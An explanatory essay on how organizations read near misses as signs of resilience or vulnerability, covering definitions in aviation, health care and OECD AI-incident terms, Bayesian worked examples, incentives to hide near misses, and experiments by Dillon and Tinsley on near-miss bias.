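# How organizations interpret near misses: learning signal or false reassurance

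## What counts as a near miss, and the two ways to read one

A near miss, or close call, is an event that had a real chance of ending in serious harm but did not, wholly or partly through luck. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and, more recently, AI developers study near misses, which are plentiful and cause no casualties. *Patient Safety* (2004), a report by the US Institute of Medicine, puts near misses in medical care at 7 to 100 times the frequency of events in which treatment harms a patient. People can read the same near miss as a warning that a system is weak or as proof that it works.

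Keys Weekly's *A Tale of Trees with Eta* describes a near miss in Key Largo, Florida, during Tropical Storm Eta in November 2020. As the storm arrived, Simona Thomson went outside to shut her fence gate and noticed that the ficus at the corner of the property looked ready to fall. It fell at about 10:30 that night, landing on the gate and missing the house. Thomson told the paper that the tree would have hit the house if the gate had been open.

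The same event can be told accurately as a warning or as reassurance. The warning is that a large, visibly unsteady tree within reach of the house fell in a storm weaker than a hurricane, with only a garden gate in its way. Any other tree of that size needs attention before the next storm. The reassurance is that the household went through a tropical storm and lost its least steady tree, yet the house was still sound because the fence took the weight.

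### The terms in use

The initiating event is the first thing that goes wrong and tests the safeguards. In Key Largo, it was the ficus falling. A barrier is a technical or human safeguard between an initiating event and harm. An accident is an event that ends in harm. A precursor is an event that contains part of the sequence leading to a serious accident.

Different fields use "incident" to mean different things. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists several uses. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, uses the word for both accidents, which result in harm, and near misses, which do not. The International Atomic Energy Agency instead separates incidents from accidents by severity, using "incident" for the lower three levels of its public severity scale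 and "accident" from level 4 upwards.

Aviation's standard definitions come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's Bureau of Air Accident Investigation, defines an incident as an occurrence other than an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". This definition is very broad and includes events that never came close to an accident. A "serious incident" is one whose circumstances indicate that an accident nearly occurred, and a note adds that a serious incident and an accident differ "only in the result". ICAO doesn't specify what must have prevented the accident, so a last-second swerve by an alert pilot and a gap that opened by pure chance both count. European Union law has a slightly different test, a "high probability of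 an accident". The two tests can give different results, since a high-risk flight can end with more room to spare than a low-risk one.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, researchers at Georgetown University's business school, include luck in their definition of a near miss. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance played a role in averting failure. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses a stricter definition, under which a near miss has some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster but, by chance, does not. This later definition seems to make chance the whole cause of the escape, while the earlier one allows for other causes. Tinsley and colleagues also exclude heroic last-minute rescues and cases in which chance spoils a good outcome,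 such as a traveller narrowly missing a flight. The gambler's "near win", a losing bet that almost paid out, is also different because chance prevented a gain.

Health care uses the term in almost the opposite sense. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), defines a near miss as an event that did not reach a patient. Its examples are a nurse who discovers a dispensing error while giving a drug and a laboratory that discovers a mislabeled specimen. In both, people caught the error during work that is partly meant to catch errors. Other health-care sources include both chance and intervention. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, quotes a definition in which the patient escapes injury "only because of chance", then extends the term to escapes through early detection. The Institute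 of Medicine lists chance, prevention and mitigation together.

The OECD's early workshops on AI used the narrow definition, under which a near miss was an event where an AI system almost caused harm and only circumstance, not safety measures, prevented it. One example was a self-driving car that fails to stop at an intersection but hits nobody. The experts later moved near misses into a broader category because they saw no objective way to determine when something had come close to causing an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to events that cause actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards expressly include near misses, but they also include circumstances in which nothing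 has happened yet. The OECD would therefore not count the AI equivalent of a harmless runway conflict as an incident, although ICAO counts the runway conflict as one. Anyone who compares incident counts across the two fields has to correct for this difference.

The definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose an AI system in a hospital pharmacy selects the wrong drug, and a nurse reads the label at the bedside and sends it back. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement would call this a near miss. For Dillon and Tinsley, the answer depends on whether the nurse reads every label or happened to glance at this one. The OECD's workshop wording would exclude the event if the check was routine, because a safety measure prevented the harm, while its published wording makes the event a hazard either way. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh observe that no generally agreed definitions exist, though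 they find the general meaning easy enough to grasp. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, consulted health-care staff, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries and still found no clear agreement on the features of a near miss.

### Luck, working barriers and mixtures of the two

The cause of the good outcome determines what an organization can expect next time. If a barrier stopped the harm as designed and would do so again, the protection was real, though the initiating event still deserves attention because it placed a demand on the barrier. If luck stopped the harm, the barriers had already failed or had never existed. The good outcome then depended on conditions such as the weather, the timing or where people were standing, which may be different next time.

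Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Thomson's garden gate was not meant to catch trees, and it could do so only because she had just closed it. Yet she had gone out in a storm to close it, which is a precaution of sorts. That the gate made the difference is her own untested judgement. The PSNet primer has a hospital example with the same structure. A nurse gives one man's pills to the other patient in a shared room. The other patient sees that they are not his, does not take them and alerts the nurse. His alertness worked as a barrier, but he was in that room by chance, and a confused patient in the same bed might have swallowed the pills.

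A model by the safety researcher Van der Schaaf, which the Institute of Medicine adopts, divides a near miss into four stages. First, human error, a technical fault or bad organization causes an initial failure. This creates a dangerous situation, in which risk is temporarily higher but nothing has yet happened. The official defences, such as double checks or standby equipment, then prove inadequate. Finally, people outside the formal scheme notice the danger, understand it and correct it in time. On this model, a near miss carries information about both weaknesses and strengths, because the planned barriers failed and an unplanned one worked. An investigator who asks only whether the system held will miss half of this information. Investigators learn more by asking which barriers the initial failure got past, which one stopped it, and whether that one will be there again.

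### The resilient and the vulnerable reading

Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that every near miss has "some plasticity in interpretation", so a person can take it as evidence that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. In the resilient reading, people conclude that the system can withstand the hazard. In the vulnerable reading, they conclude that it almost failed and could fail next time. Tinsley and colleagues describe the first group as seeing a disaster that did not occur and the second as seeing a disaster that almost happened. The same facts can lead to either reading, depending on whether people compare the event with a normal day or with a catastrophe. Dillon adds that details of the harm the event could have done push people towards the vulnerable reading.

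Counting near misses does not settle how to read them. In Georgetown University's press release about their study of American airlines, *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley cite a month of ground-radar data from four airports. No aircraft collided on a taxiway, but pairs of aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta, 8 times at New York's Kennedy airport, 6 times at Minneapolis–St. Paul and 5 times at Memphis. The researchers ask whether Atlanta's record means a greater risk of a future collision or a greater skill at handling aircraft close together. The press release says that near-collision conditions arise 31 percent more often at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but its own counts give Atlanta the lower rate, about 8.3 per 100,000 aircraft interactions (21 in 253,360) compared with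 about 9.3 at Minneapolis (6 in 64,607). The rate at Memphis is about 30 (5 in 16,433). With so few events, a ranking means little, and a low count can be read in the same two ways as a high one.

Neither reading is an error in itself. A manager who credits a barrier that really worked is making the resilient reading and may be right. Near-miss bias is the tendency to judge a near miss as a success even when luck prevented the harm, and so to feel safer and take more risk afterwards. Knowing that luck was involved does not seem to remove the bias. In Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), Dillon said that people may acknowledge the role of chance and still come to see the good outcome as more of a sure thing.

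### Outcome bias and normalization of deviance

Two concepts explain how the mistake arises, and writers on safety often confuse them. The first is outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It can arise from a single event. For example, a project manager skips a test, the spacecraft survives by chance, and colleagues rate the manager about as highly as one whose mission had no near miss. Dillon and Tinsley found roughly this when they presented such cases to students and NASA staff.

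Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier ones did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. It happens over a series of events, and the standard itself changes. The airline researchers illustrate it with Southwest Flight 1455, which on March 5, 2000 broke through a 14-foot metal blast fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had flown a "slam dunk" landing, a steep and fast approach that had worked before. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. There, the same approach would have ended in an ordinary landing, with no one noticing that the extra length had prevented an accident.

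Outcome bias and normalization can occur separately. A review board can excuse one lucky decision and change no rule, which is outcome bias alone. Crews can also normalize a steeper approach without anyone judging a particular decision to be good, because after enough uneventful landings nobody notices that a decision is being made. An organization can counter outcome bias by reviewing decisions on what people knew beforehand, but to counter normalization it needs a fixed record of the original standard and someone who compares current practice with it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, described a "pattern of acceptance" at NASA that tolerated foam strikes "without sufficient engineering justification", a sign that the standard had moved by habit.

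### The case for each reading

There is a serious argument for taking some reassurance from a near miss. A real initiating event exercises a system in ways that no inspection or paper analysis can, so a dam that has stood through a flood deserves more trust than an untried one. Probability theory supports this up to a point. The argument is more modest than the assumption of the shuttle managers described in The Space Review's *The thin line between success and catastrophe*, who took successful flights as proof that everything was working properly. The informal recoveries that the Institute of Medicine describes are also strengths, which staff provide daily and managers rarely record. The London School of Economics' *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) raises the danger of reacting to every weak signal, and organizations have limited attention. The Institute of Medicine reports that in most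 health-care organizations, learning from one incident at a time already consumes most of the improvement budget.

People who have investigated accidents take the other side. *Learning from Success* quotes Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and writer on industrial safety, who called near misses "warnings of coming events". The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, objected to NASA taking comfort from rocket seals that had eroded in flight without failing, because the seals were not designed to erode at all. "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred", he wrote, in lines that Vision's *Looking Uphill* reprints. On this view, surviving a test is worse than uninformative, because people learn from it to ignore the danger. In *Interpreting Near Misses*, a piece for the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA), the risk-communication consultant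 Peter Sandman writes that most people have never had a serious accident, so they conclude from experience that precautions are unnecessary and see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens.

Each argument depends on an assumption that can be wrong. The resilient reading assumes that a barrier prevented the harm and that the next hazard will resemble the last. Kletz's warning assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes. Most safety experts have believed this since the 1930s, but the Institute of Medicine judged in 2004 that nobody had firmly established it for health care. Research on railways had found largely the same pattern of failures behind both. A study of medication errors had more mixed results. Modest overdoses did harm more often than massive ones because staff were more likely to carry them out, although the underlying cause, a lack of knowledge about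 the drugs, was similar. Caught errors can therefore include a larger share of obvious mistakes than errors as a whole.

We therefore need evidence on when people in organizations read a near miss as a sign of resilience or of vulnerability, and on when that reading is correct.

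## What a survived close call is evidence of

Bayes' rule shows how far a near miss should change an organization's view of its own safety. To get the updated odds of one explanation over another, the rule multiplies the odds before the event by how many times more probable the event is under the first explanation than under the second. Few organizations have the numbers for this calculation, but even invented numbers can show which part of a near miss should worry people and which part should reassure them.

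### A worked example

Suppose a company does not know whether one of its systems is sound or fragile, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. An accident happens when an initiating event occurs and the barrier fails. In a sound system, an initiating event occurs in 1% of operations and the barrier fails in 1% of those cases. In a fragile system, those figures are 10% and 20%.

One day the initiating event occurs and the barrier holds. The chance of this in any one operation is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 in a fragile system and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in a sound one. The probability that the system is fragile therefore rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.0099), or about 89%.

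Now suppose the company logs only whether an accident happened, so it records the same operation as "no accident". A fragile system avoids an accident in 98% of operations and a sound one in 99.99%. The probability that the system is fragile therefore falls slightly, to 49.5%, whereas recording the near miss raised it.

| What the company records for one operation | Chance in a sound system | Chance in a fragile system | Probability of "fragile" afterwards |
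|---|---|---|---|
| No initiating event | 0.99 | 0.90 | 47.6% |
| Initiating event, barrier holds | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 89.0% |
| Accident | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 99.5% |
| "No accident", with no further detail | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 49.5% |

The near miss is about eight times as probable in the fragile system, because the initiating event is 10 times as frequent there and the barrier is 0.81 times as likely to stop it (10 × 0.81 ≈ 8). The vulnerable reading is based on the barrier having been tested, which is evidence of fragility, and the resilient reading is based on the barrier having held, which is mild evidence of resilience. Both are correct about their own part of the event, but in this example the evidence of fragility is much stronger, even though the barrier worked perfectly.

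The conclusion also depends on how likely fragility seemed beforehand. A company that had good reason to put the probability of "fragile" at only 5% would raise it to about 30% after the same near miss. That is high enough to justify an investigation but not yet high enough to conclude that "fragile" is correct.

Over many operations, a record of accidents alone can support a very different conclusion from one that includes near misses. A hundred operations without an accident lower the probability that a system is fragile from 50% to about 12%. Some reassurance is justified, because a fragile system would get through a hundred operations unharmed only about 13% of the time. But if the same operations included ten near misses, the odds that the system is fragile exceed 200,000 to 1. With one near miss, the probability that it is fragile falls below 0.1%. The system becomes more likely to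 be fragile than sound between four and five near misses. A count of near misses is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many a sound system would produce.

### When the resilient reading is correct

The close call in the example was alarming only because initiating events occur at different rates in safe and unsafe systems. When the rates are the same, surviving a close call is only reassuring, because it is evidence only of how well the barrier performed. Storms, for instance, strike well-built and badly built dams equally often, and an engineer who cuts the power to test a backup generator decides how often the test happens.

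If, as before, a fragile barrier holds 80% of the time and a sound one 99%, one successful hold lowers the probability that the barrier is fragile from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%. The probability of holding ten times in a row is about 0.107 for a fragile barrier and 0.904 for a sound one. Ten independent holds therefore lower the probability that the barrier is fragile to about 11%, and a manager is right to feel safer after them.

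A single near miss is still evidence that the system is sound if initiating events are less than about 24% more frequent in the fragile system than in the sound one. Above that threshold, it is evidence of fragility, because the occurrence of the event counts against the system more than its survival counts in its favor.

A barrier holding once is weak evidence that it is reliable, because even a poor barrier holds most of the time. The strength of the evidence also depends on which failure rate people are trying to rule out. Ten holds are strong evidence against a 20% failure rate, but they lower the probability of a 5% failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. An organization that needs a barrier to fail less than once in a thousand demands can't establish that from ten successes, or even a hundred, and would need a very long run of them.

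### Where the reassurance breaks down

The figure of 11% assumes that the ten holds were independent. Suppose a backup pump has started ten times, always in summer, and its weakness is that the fuel thickens in the cold. If it started on one warm day, it would have started on the other nine, so the ten starts are about as much evidence as one, and the probability that the pump is fragile should be nearer 45%. Barriers can also depend on each other. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000 if they are independent. If they share a power supply that fails once in 200 demands, they will fail together about fifty times as often. A near miss in which one barrier caught what the other let through then gives a false picture of how much protection remains.

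Another mistake is to count luck as a barrier. Suppose the barrier fails, but nobody is harmed because the room happens to be empty. With initiating events equally frequent in both systems, a barrier failure is 20 times as probable in the fragile system (0.20 against 0.01), which puts the probability that the system is fragile at about 95%. Someone who logs the event as a successful hold gets 45% instead. The chance that the room was empty doesn't affect the result if it is the same in both systems, so investigators need to find out that luck prevented the harm, but they don't need to estimate how lucky the escape was.

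*Flirting with Disaster*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that tires on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had burst and penetrated the fuel tanks on five flights before the crash of 2000. Treating those flights as evidence of strength because the aircraft survived ignores the breached fuel tanks.

The system may also change between tests, so an estimate based on all the results may be out of date. If a barrier has held ten times but the company replaced its maintenance contractor after the eighth, only the last two holds are evidence about the present barrier, and the probability that it is fragile should be about 40%. Wear has the same effect more gradually, and so does reassurance when managers respond to a run of good results by reducing the safety margins that produced them.

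### How organizations learn from very few events

The calculation needs a record of initiating events, which barrier worked, and what changed in between. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, give reasons to doubt that organizations will keep such a record. In their review, organizations learn by turning lessons from experience into routines (rules, procedures and habits of work). An organization uses a routine more after it meets a target and less after it misses one, and it distinguishes success from failure more sharply than degrees of either. If the target is "no accidents", a near miss counts as a success, and the organization gives some of the credit to the procedure that nearly caused the accident.

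Levitt and March call learning superstitious when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how actions and outcomes are connected. One cause is a target so easy that nearly any routine meets it. In the worked example, a crew in a fragile system meets the target of "no accident" in 98% of operations. Any procedure will seem to work, and the crew will grow attached to whichever one it happened to adopt early on. Levitt and March also argue that because firms promote managers for good results, top executives overestimate their control over the risks their organizations face.

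People who opposed a policy, or who feel no responsibility for it, have little reason to celebrate when it survives a close call, and new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. Levitt and March conclude that organizations evaluate their outcomes more negatively, or with more mixed feelings, than individuals do. This tendency is weaker where the leadership is stable and the organization is closely knit. This suggests that a settled, harmonious management team is more prone to near-miss bias than a quarrelsome one, although Levitt and March do not discuss near misses in those terms.

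Serious accidents are too rare for an organization to learn from by trial and error. Organizations can pool their experience, but they will overestimate how much they know if the pooled cases are not independent, and some of what they learn from others may be their own earlier beliefs repeated back to them. Levitt and March also warn against frequent small changes, because an organization that keeps changing a system before understanding it tends to drift at random.

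*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines two ways organizations can learn when they have few cases to study. They can experience rare events more richly, or they can simulate experience they never had. Near misses belong to the second approach. March and colleagues call them near-histories, events that almost happened and that an organization can study nearly as if they had. A company that has had no accidents can therefore learn from the ones it nearly had. March and colleagues also saw that an avoided collision is evidence of both danger and safety.

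According to the US National Academies' report *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), some industries started looking for accident precursors because they had so few accidents to study. Others, including hospitals, copied the idea. Aviation and nuclear power have done this work the longest, and the US nuclear regulator estimates how likely some events were to lead to reactor damage.

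Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, describe how people can experience an event more richly. People ask what the event means while it is still unfolding, instead of waiting for the outcome. They collect interpretations from many colleagues, who may draw different lessons from the same incident, and bring out disagreements about which outcomes matter. After a near miss, this last step could show that an operations manager sees an on-time delivery where an engineer sees a safety margin used up. Beck and Plowman also say that middle managers are well placed to lead this process, since they hear from both executives and front-line staff and can keep conflicting views alive early on before combining them. Their evidence is one illustration, the Columbia disaster, in which they argue that middle managers were too little involved. They did not test the model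 on other organizations.

Collecting interpretations can make it harder for an organization to reach the agreement it needs before it can act. March and colleagues describe a balance between reaching agreement and interpreting history correctly, and they do not claim that the methods they observed achieve either. Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) call the two standards reliability, meaning that people share a stable and public understanding, and validity, meaning that the understanding helps them predict and control events. They criticize existing models for leaving out conflict and politics by assuming that people in organizations always want valid knowledge. A divided organization can easily agree that "the system held" because this blames nobody, so the interpretation is reliable in their sense even when it is wrong.

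The organizational theorist Jerker Denrell identified a distortion in learning from others that he called the undersampling of failure. Managers study the organizations they can observe, and many that failed no longer exist. Suppose that 500 sound sites and 500 fragile sites, with the same probabilities as before, each run a hundred operations, and that any accident closes the site. About 495 sound sites and 66 fragile ones survive, all with no accidents. If looser practices also save money, the 66 will look like the best-managed sites, and a consultant who visits only survivors will recommend their methods. Including the 434 fragile sites that closed would correct this impression.

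### Can organizations treat close calls as failures?

Some scholars believe that well-run organizations can overcome these problems. High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organizations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents, in fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and defense. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two of its best-known writers, name "preoccupation with failure" as one of the habits these organizations share, meaning that their staff treat every close call as a failure. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (2025) similarly defines a near-miss error as an unintentional and potentially preventable departure from a goal or standard that has a neutral outcome, so a departure can count as an error even when it causes no harm.

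The worked example supports this habit, but a rule that every close call is a failure would overstate the danger when initiating events come from outside, as with the dam and the storm. The rule makes more sense as an instruction to investigate than as a verdict on the system. Until someone has examined the event, nobody knows whether a barrier or luck prevented the harm, and in the calculation above, that is the difference between 45% and 95%. The investigation may well find that the system was resilient.

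The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that even this would be enough. In his theory of normal accidents, some systems are both interactively complex, meaning that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Accidents are "normal" in such systems because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. A near miss reveals one dangerous combination, but a system with only 50 components has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 possible sets of three. Adding a backup creates more combinations because it adds a component. Perrow thought safety could improve where people could simplify the system, and that this had happened in air traffic control.

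Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons and sided more with Perrow, citing close calls that the military had survived. He argued that organizations have trouble learning from such events because the causes are often unclear, people who fear blame slant their reports, and secrecy stops lessons from reaching other units. Yet the close calls he collected can be read as support for either theory, since no accidental nuclear detonation occurred. Counting survived close calls can't settle the dispute, for the same reason that "no accident" in the company's log was weak evidence.

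Denrell's objection also applies to high-reliability theory. Researchers who choose organizations for their excellent records will include some that were merely lucky, and the habits they find there may be common among organizations that later had accidents. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) proposes an incident learning system as a bridge between high-reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory. By Perrow's argument, such a system is still limited, because it can remove only the combinations of failures that people have already met.

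### Why workers conceal near misses and firms decline to record them

All of these arguments assume that somebody reports the near miss. Bakshi and Peura, in *Prevent or Report?* (2022), built a mathematical model in which both workers and managers can have good financial reasons not to. The firm usually can't see near misses itself, so it depends on reports from an employee or contractor (the "agent" in economics), who is also responsible for the precautions that prevent them. The firm also can't fully observe how careful the agent is, a problem economists call moral hazard. The usual remedy is to reward carefulness financially, which means the agent earns more than the firm would have to pay for the effort alone.

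Reporting a near miss puts those earnings at risk. The firm investigates, finds the root cause and improves the process. The improved process replaces some of the agent's care, so the firm no longer needs to pay as much for it. An agent who foresees this doesn't report. In an earlier version of *Prevent or Report?*, the agent is a contractor whose compensation falls after a report.

More surprisingly, even when the agent is willing to report near misses, the firm may prefer not to record them and to strengthen the incentives for precaution instead. A plausible explanation is that a count of near misses cannot serve well as both a source of learning and a basis for incentives. If near misses are partly a sign of carelessness, penalizing them encourages care but also punishes anyone who reports one. A firm that wants honest reports has to soften the penalty, which weakens the agent's incentive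 to be careful. Bakshi and Peura point out that whether the agent doesn't report near misses or the firm chooses not to record them, the firm relies on its existing precautions and loses the chance to make the process itself safer. They offer the model as an explanation of why disaster inquiries keep finding unreported or ignored near misses, even at sophisticated firms. The model shows that rational people could behave this way, but not how often they do.

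A reward for few near misses suppresses reports when workers expect to gain more by concealing them. Suppose a worker receives $500 for each quarter without a recorded near miss and loses $2,000 if a manager uncovers a concealed one. If the worker puts the chance of discovery at 5%, concealment costs $100 on average and protects $500. The worker will report only if conscience, concern for colleagues or a separate reward outweighs the $400 difference. The first report forfeits the bonus, so the scheme discourages it more than later reports that quarter. This problem doesn't arise if the count comes from an instrument that the worker doesn't control, such as the ground radar at the four airports, and a bonus for low numbers can then reward prevention.

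Suppressed reports can also make a fragile site look safer than a sound one. In the worked example, the sound system has about one near miss per hundred operations and the fragile system has about eight. If staff at the sound site report every near miss and staff at the fragile site report a tenth of them, the logs will contain about 1.0 and 0.8 per hundred operations, so a head office that rewards the lower number will reward the fragile site.

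A study in the National Academies' volume re-examined 50 reports from a Dutch chemical plant that had built a successful reporting culture. Workers there freely reported minor damage, dangerous situations and many near misses, but the researchers found very few reports in which people described their own errors. A head office could take the plant's volume of reports as a sign of openness and still learn little about the mistakes that only the person who made them had noticed.

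*Analysis and Implications of the Management of Near-Miss Events* includes these motives in its game-theoretic models. Some employees want to report for their own reasons, others are averse to reporting, and the manager decides how much to spend on encouraging them. Paying for reports or requiring a fixed number is also risky. Bhattacharya (2019), writing about merchant shipping, asks whether quotas for near-miss reports lower their quality. A crew with a monthly quota can meet it with trivial events, which fills the log with near misses that give little information about the safety barriers.

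## Experiments on how people judge near misses

Money and fear of blame can explain why people keep quiet about near misses they recognize, but not why people with nothing to hide so often mistake near misses for ordinary successes. In a 2023 overview of her research, Tinsley blames some of the missed lessons on dysfunctional leadership but adds that more basic psychological factors also contribute. She and Dillon began studying those factors in the years after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, partly with NASA funding.

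Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented stories that ask the reader for a judgement or decision. The researchers write several versions of a story, randomly assign each participant to read one, and compare the answers. Random assignment spreads cautious and reckless people roughly evenly across the versions, so a difference in answers too large to be due to chance must come from the difference between the stories. The comparison does not show whether the same people would behave that way at work.

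### Rating the manager of a lucky mission

Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version, a failure in another and a near miss in the third. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. The NASA participants showed this pattern too.

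The gap in ratings between the failure and the other two outcomes is outcome bias. Unlike the success story, which reveals little about how dangerous the manager's decisions were, the near-miss story shows that they would have ended in failure with worse luck. That is a reason to rate the manager lower, but participants seem to have made little use of it. The near-miss and success ratings were similar but not identical, though, and a modest sample can hide a small penalty.

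Dillon and Tinsley call the failure to hold managers accountable for near misses a lost opportunity for both the manager and the organization. Holding managers accountable could backfire if done crudely, because people in Bakshi and Peura's model conceal near misses that would cost them money. Reviews that judge decisions by what people knew beforehand avoid this problem because they don't penalize the near miss itself.

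### The Mars rover and two kinds of risk

Rating someone else has no consequences for the rater, so in a second set of studies Dillon and Tinsley had participants make the risky choice themselves. They operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on and risk damaging a wheel or to stop. Screenshots in the studies' electronic supplement show that both groups saw data on past failures, and that one group also read a final paragraph of near-miss information that the control group did not see. People who read that paragraph chose the riskier option more readily.

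To explain this, Dillon and Tinsley separate calculated risk from felt risk. Calculated risk is a statistical figure, such as the probability that a wheel will fail. Felt risk is how dangerous the situation seems. In a hypothetical case where failure data give the wheel a 30% chance of breaking on the next drive, someone who has just read about earlier drives that ended well may still put the chance at 30% but feel that the drive is fairly safe. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near-miss information lowers felt risk without necessarily lowering the probability people assign to a failure. They speculate that people form felt risk by association, linking the situation to similar ones that turned out well, and calculated risk by following rules.

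Dillon and Tinsley also considered whether participants were rationally updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If people had learned from the near misses that the wheel was sturdier than the data suggested, their estimates of the probability of failure should have fallen along with their fear, but they did not necessarily do so. However, participants who have just read a failure rate may simply repeat it when asked, whatever they believe, so an unchanged answer is poor evidence of an unchanged belief.

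If the distinction is right, near-miss bias will not show up in an organization's paperwork. Project staff often keep a risk register, a list of hazards with an estimated probability for each. These estimates could stay the same after a near miss while the people who use them become more willing to take risks.

### Flood insurance and evacuation

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied households instead of space projects. ASIS International's summary for security managers, *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), describes the first experiment. About 100 people, a mix of MBA students and "risk-interested participants", imagined that they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether they wanted flood insurance. One group received no information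 about past near misses, another learned of a near miss the year before, and a third learned of near misses in the past three seasons. People with near-miss information were less likely to buy the insurance.

Participants with a special interest in risk also behaved less protectively, even though familiarity with the subject should protect people against the bias if anything does. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release on the research, calls these participants "professional risk experts". That is a stronger claim than ASIS International's wording supports, since an interest in hazards does not show that someone has ever had to estimate one.

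The sample was also small, with about 33 people in each of the three groups if they were equal in size. If around half the people in two such groups buy insurance, the groups must differ by about 24 percentage points to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance. Because only large estimates pass this test, small studies with significant results tend to exaggerate the effect. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

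It is harder to say whether the participants were wrong, since a house that comes through a storm unharmed gives its owner some reason for comfort. The second experiment, about evacuating before a hurricane, partly answered this objection. Dillon and colleagues varied the stated probability of damage, and near-miss information still made people less protective. For someone who believes the stated probability, a lucky escape last year should change very little, and relaxing because of it is a mistake.

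### "Did not happen" and "almost happened"

Tinsley and colleagues then examined whether a near miss could also make people more careful. They used three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. Their participants had varying levels of real expertise with hazards. In all three settings, people who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next situation and made riskier decisions, such as taking no protective measures. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

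People who read an alarming account of a near miss seem to take more precautions than people who read a reassuring one, but not many more than people who heard of no near miss at all. Sandman, reviewing this research in his AIHA column, writes that people who learn of a vulnerable near miss, one that almost became a disaster, take precautions about as often as people with no near-miss information. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a consistent result. In its hurricane experiment, people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people with no information or people whose near miss came with salient bad consequences. A safety manager who tells staff about a close call, and stresses how close it was, may therefore only make them as cautious as they would have been without the story.

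Sandman suggests why such stories misfire. Safety professionals believe they know roughly how many near misses of a given kind occur for every accident. If there is one accident for every fifty near misses, a rise from 10 near misses a year to 20 raises the expected number of accidents from 0.2 to 0.4, which is a warning. Most employees have no such ratio in mind, so they treat each near miss as further evidence that accidents are rare. Sandman considers this inference natural and rational. He therefore advises safety professionals to prove that the behaviour leads to accidents often enough to matter before they use a near miss as a lesson. He had found no study that tested his explanation, although it would be easy to test by giving the ratio to half of the participants in a vignette experiment.

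The reversal may reflect a difference in facts as well as wording. In a strict framing experiment, both versions present the same facts in different ways, but the bad consequences in the 2015 experiment were themselves facts. A storm that does visible damage is stronger evidence of danger than one that leaves no trace, so participants who reacted with more caution may have been reasoning well. Random assignment shows that the alarming version changed their decisions, but not whether a change of emphasis alone would have done so.

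Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) studied near misses in terrorism, such as a bomb that fails to detonate, in *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*. One more hurricane adds little to what Floridians know about hurricanes, but a failed bombing can reveal to the public that someone is trying to kill people. The attempt can then matter more than its lucky failure, giving people good reason to become more afraid.

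### Why a lucky escape is reassuring

A mediator is the step through which a cause produces its effect. To test for one, researchers check that the near miss changes the mediator, that the mediator predicts the decision, and that the near miss predicts the decision less strongly once they control for the mediator. In the 2008 rover studies, the mediator was perceived risk. The 2012 account is similar, in that people who interpret a near miss as resilience underestimate the danger and then act on that estimate.

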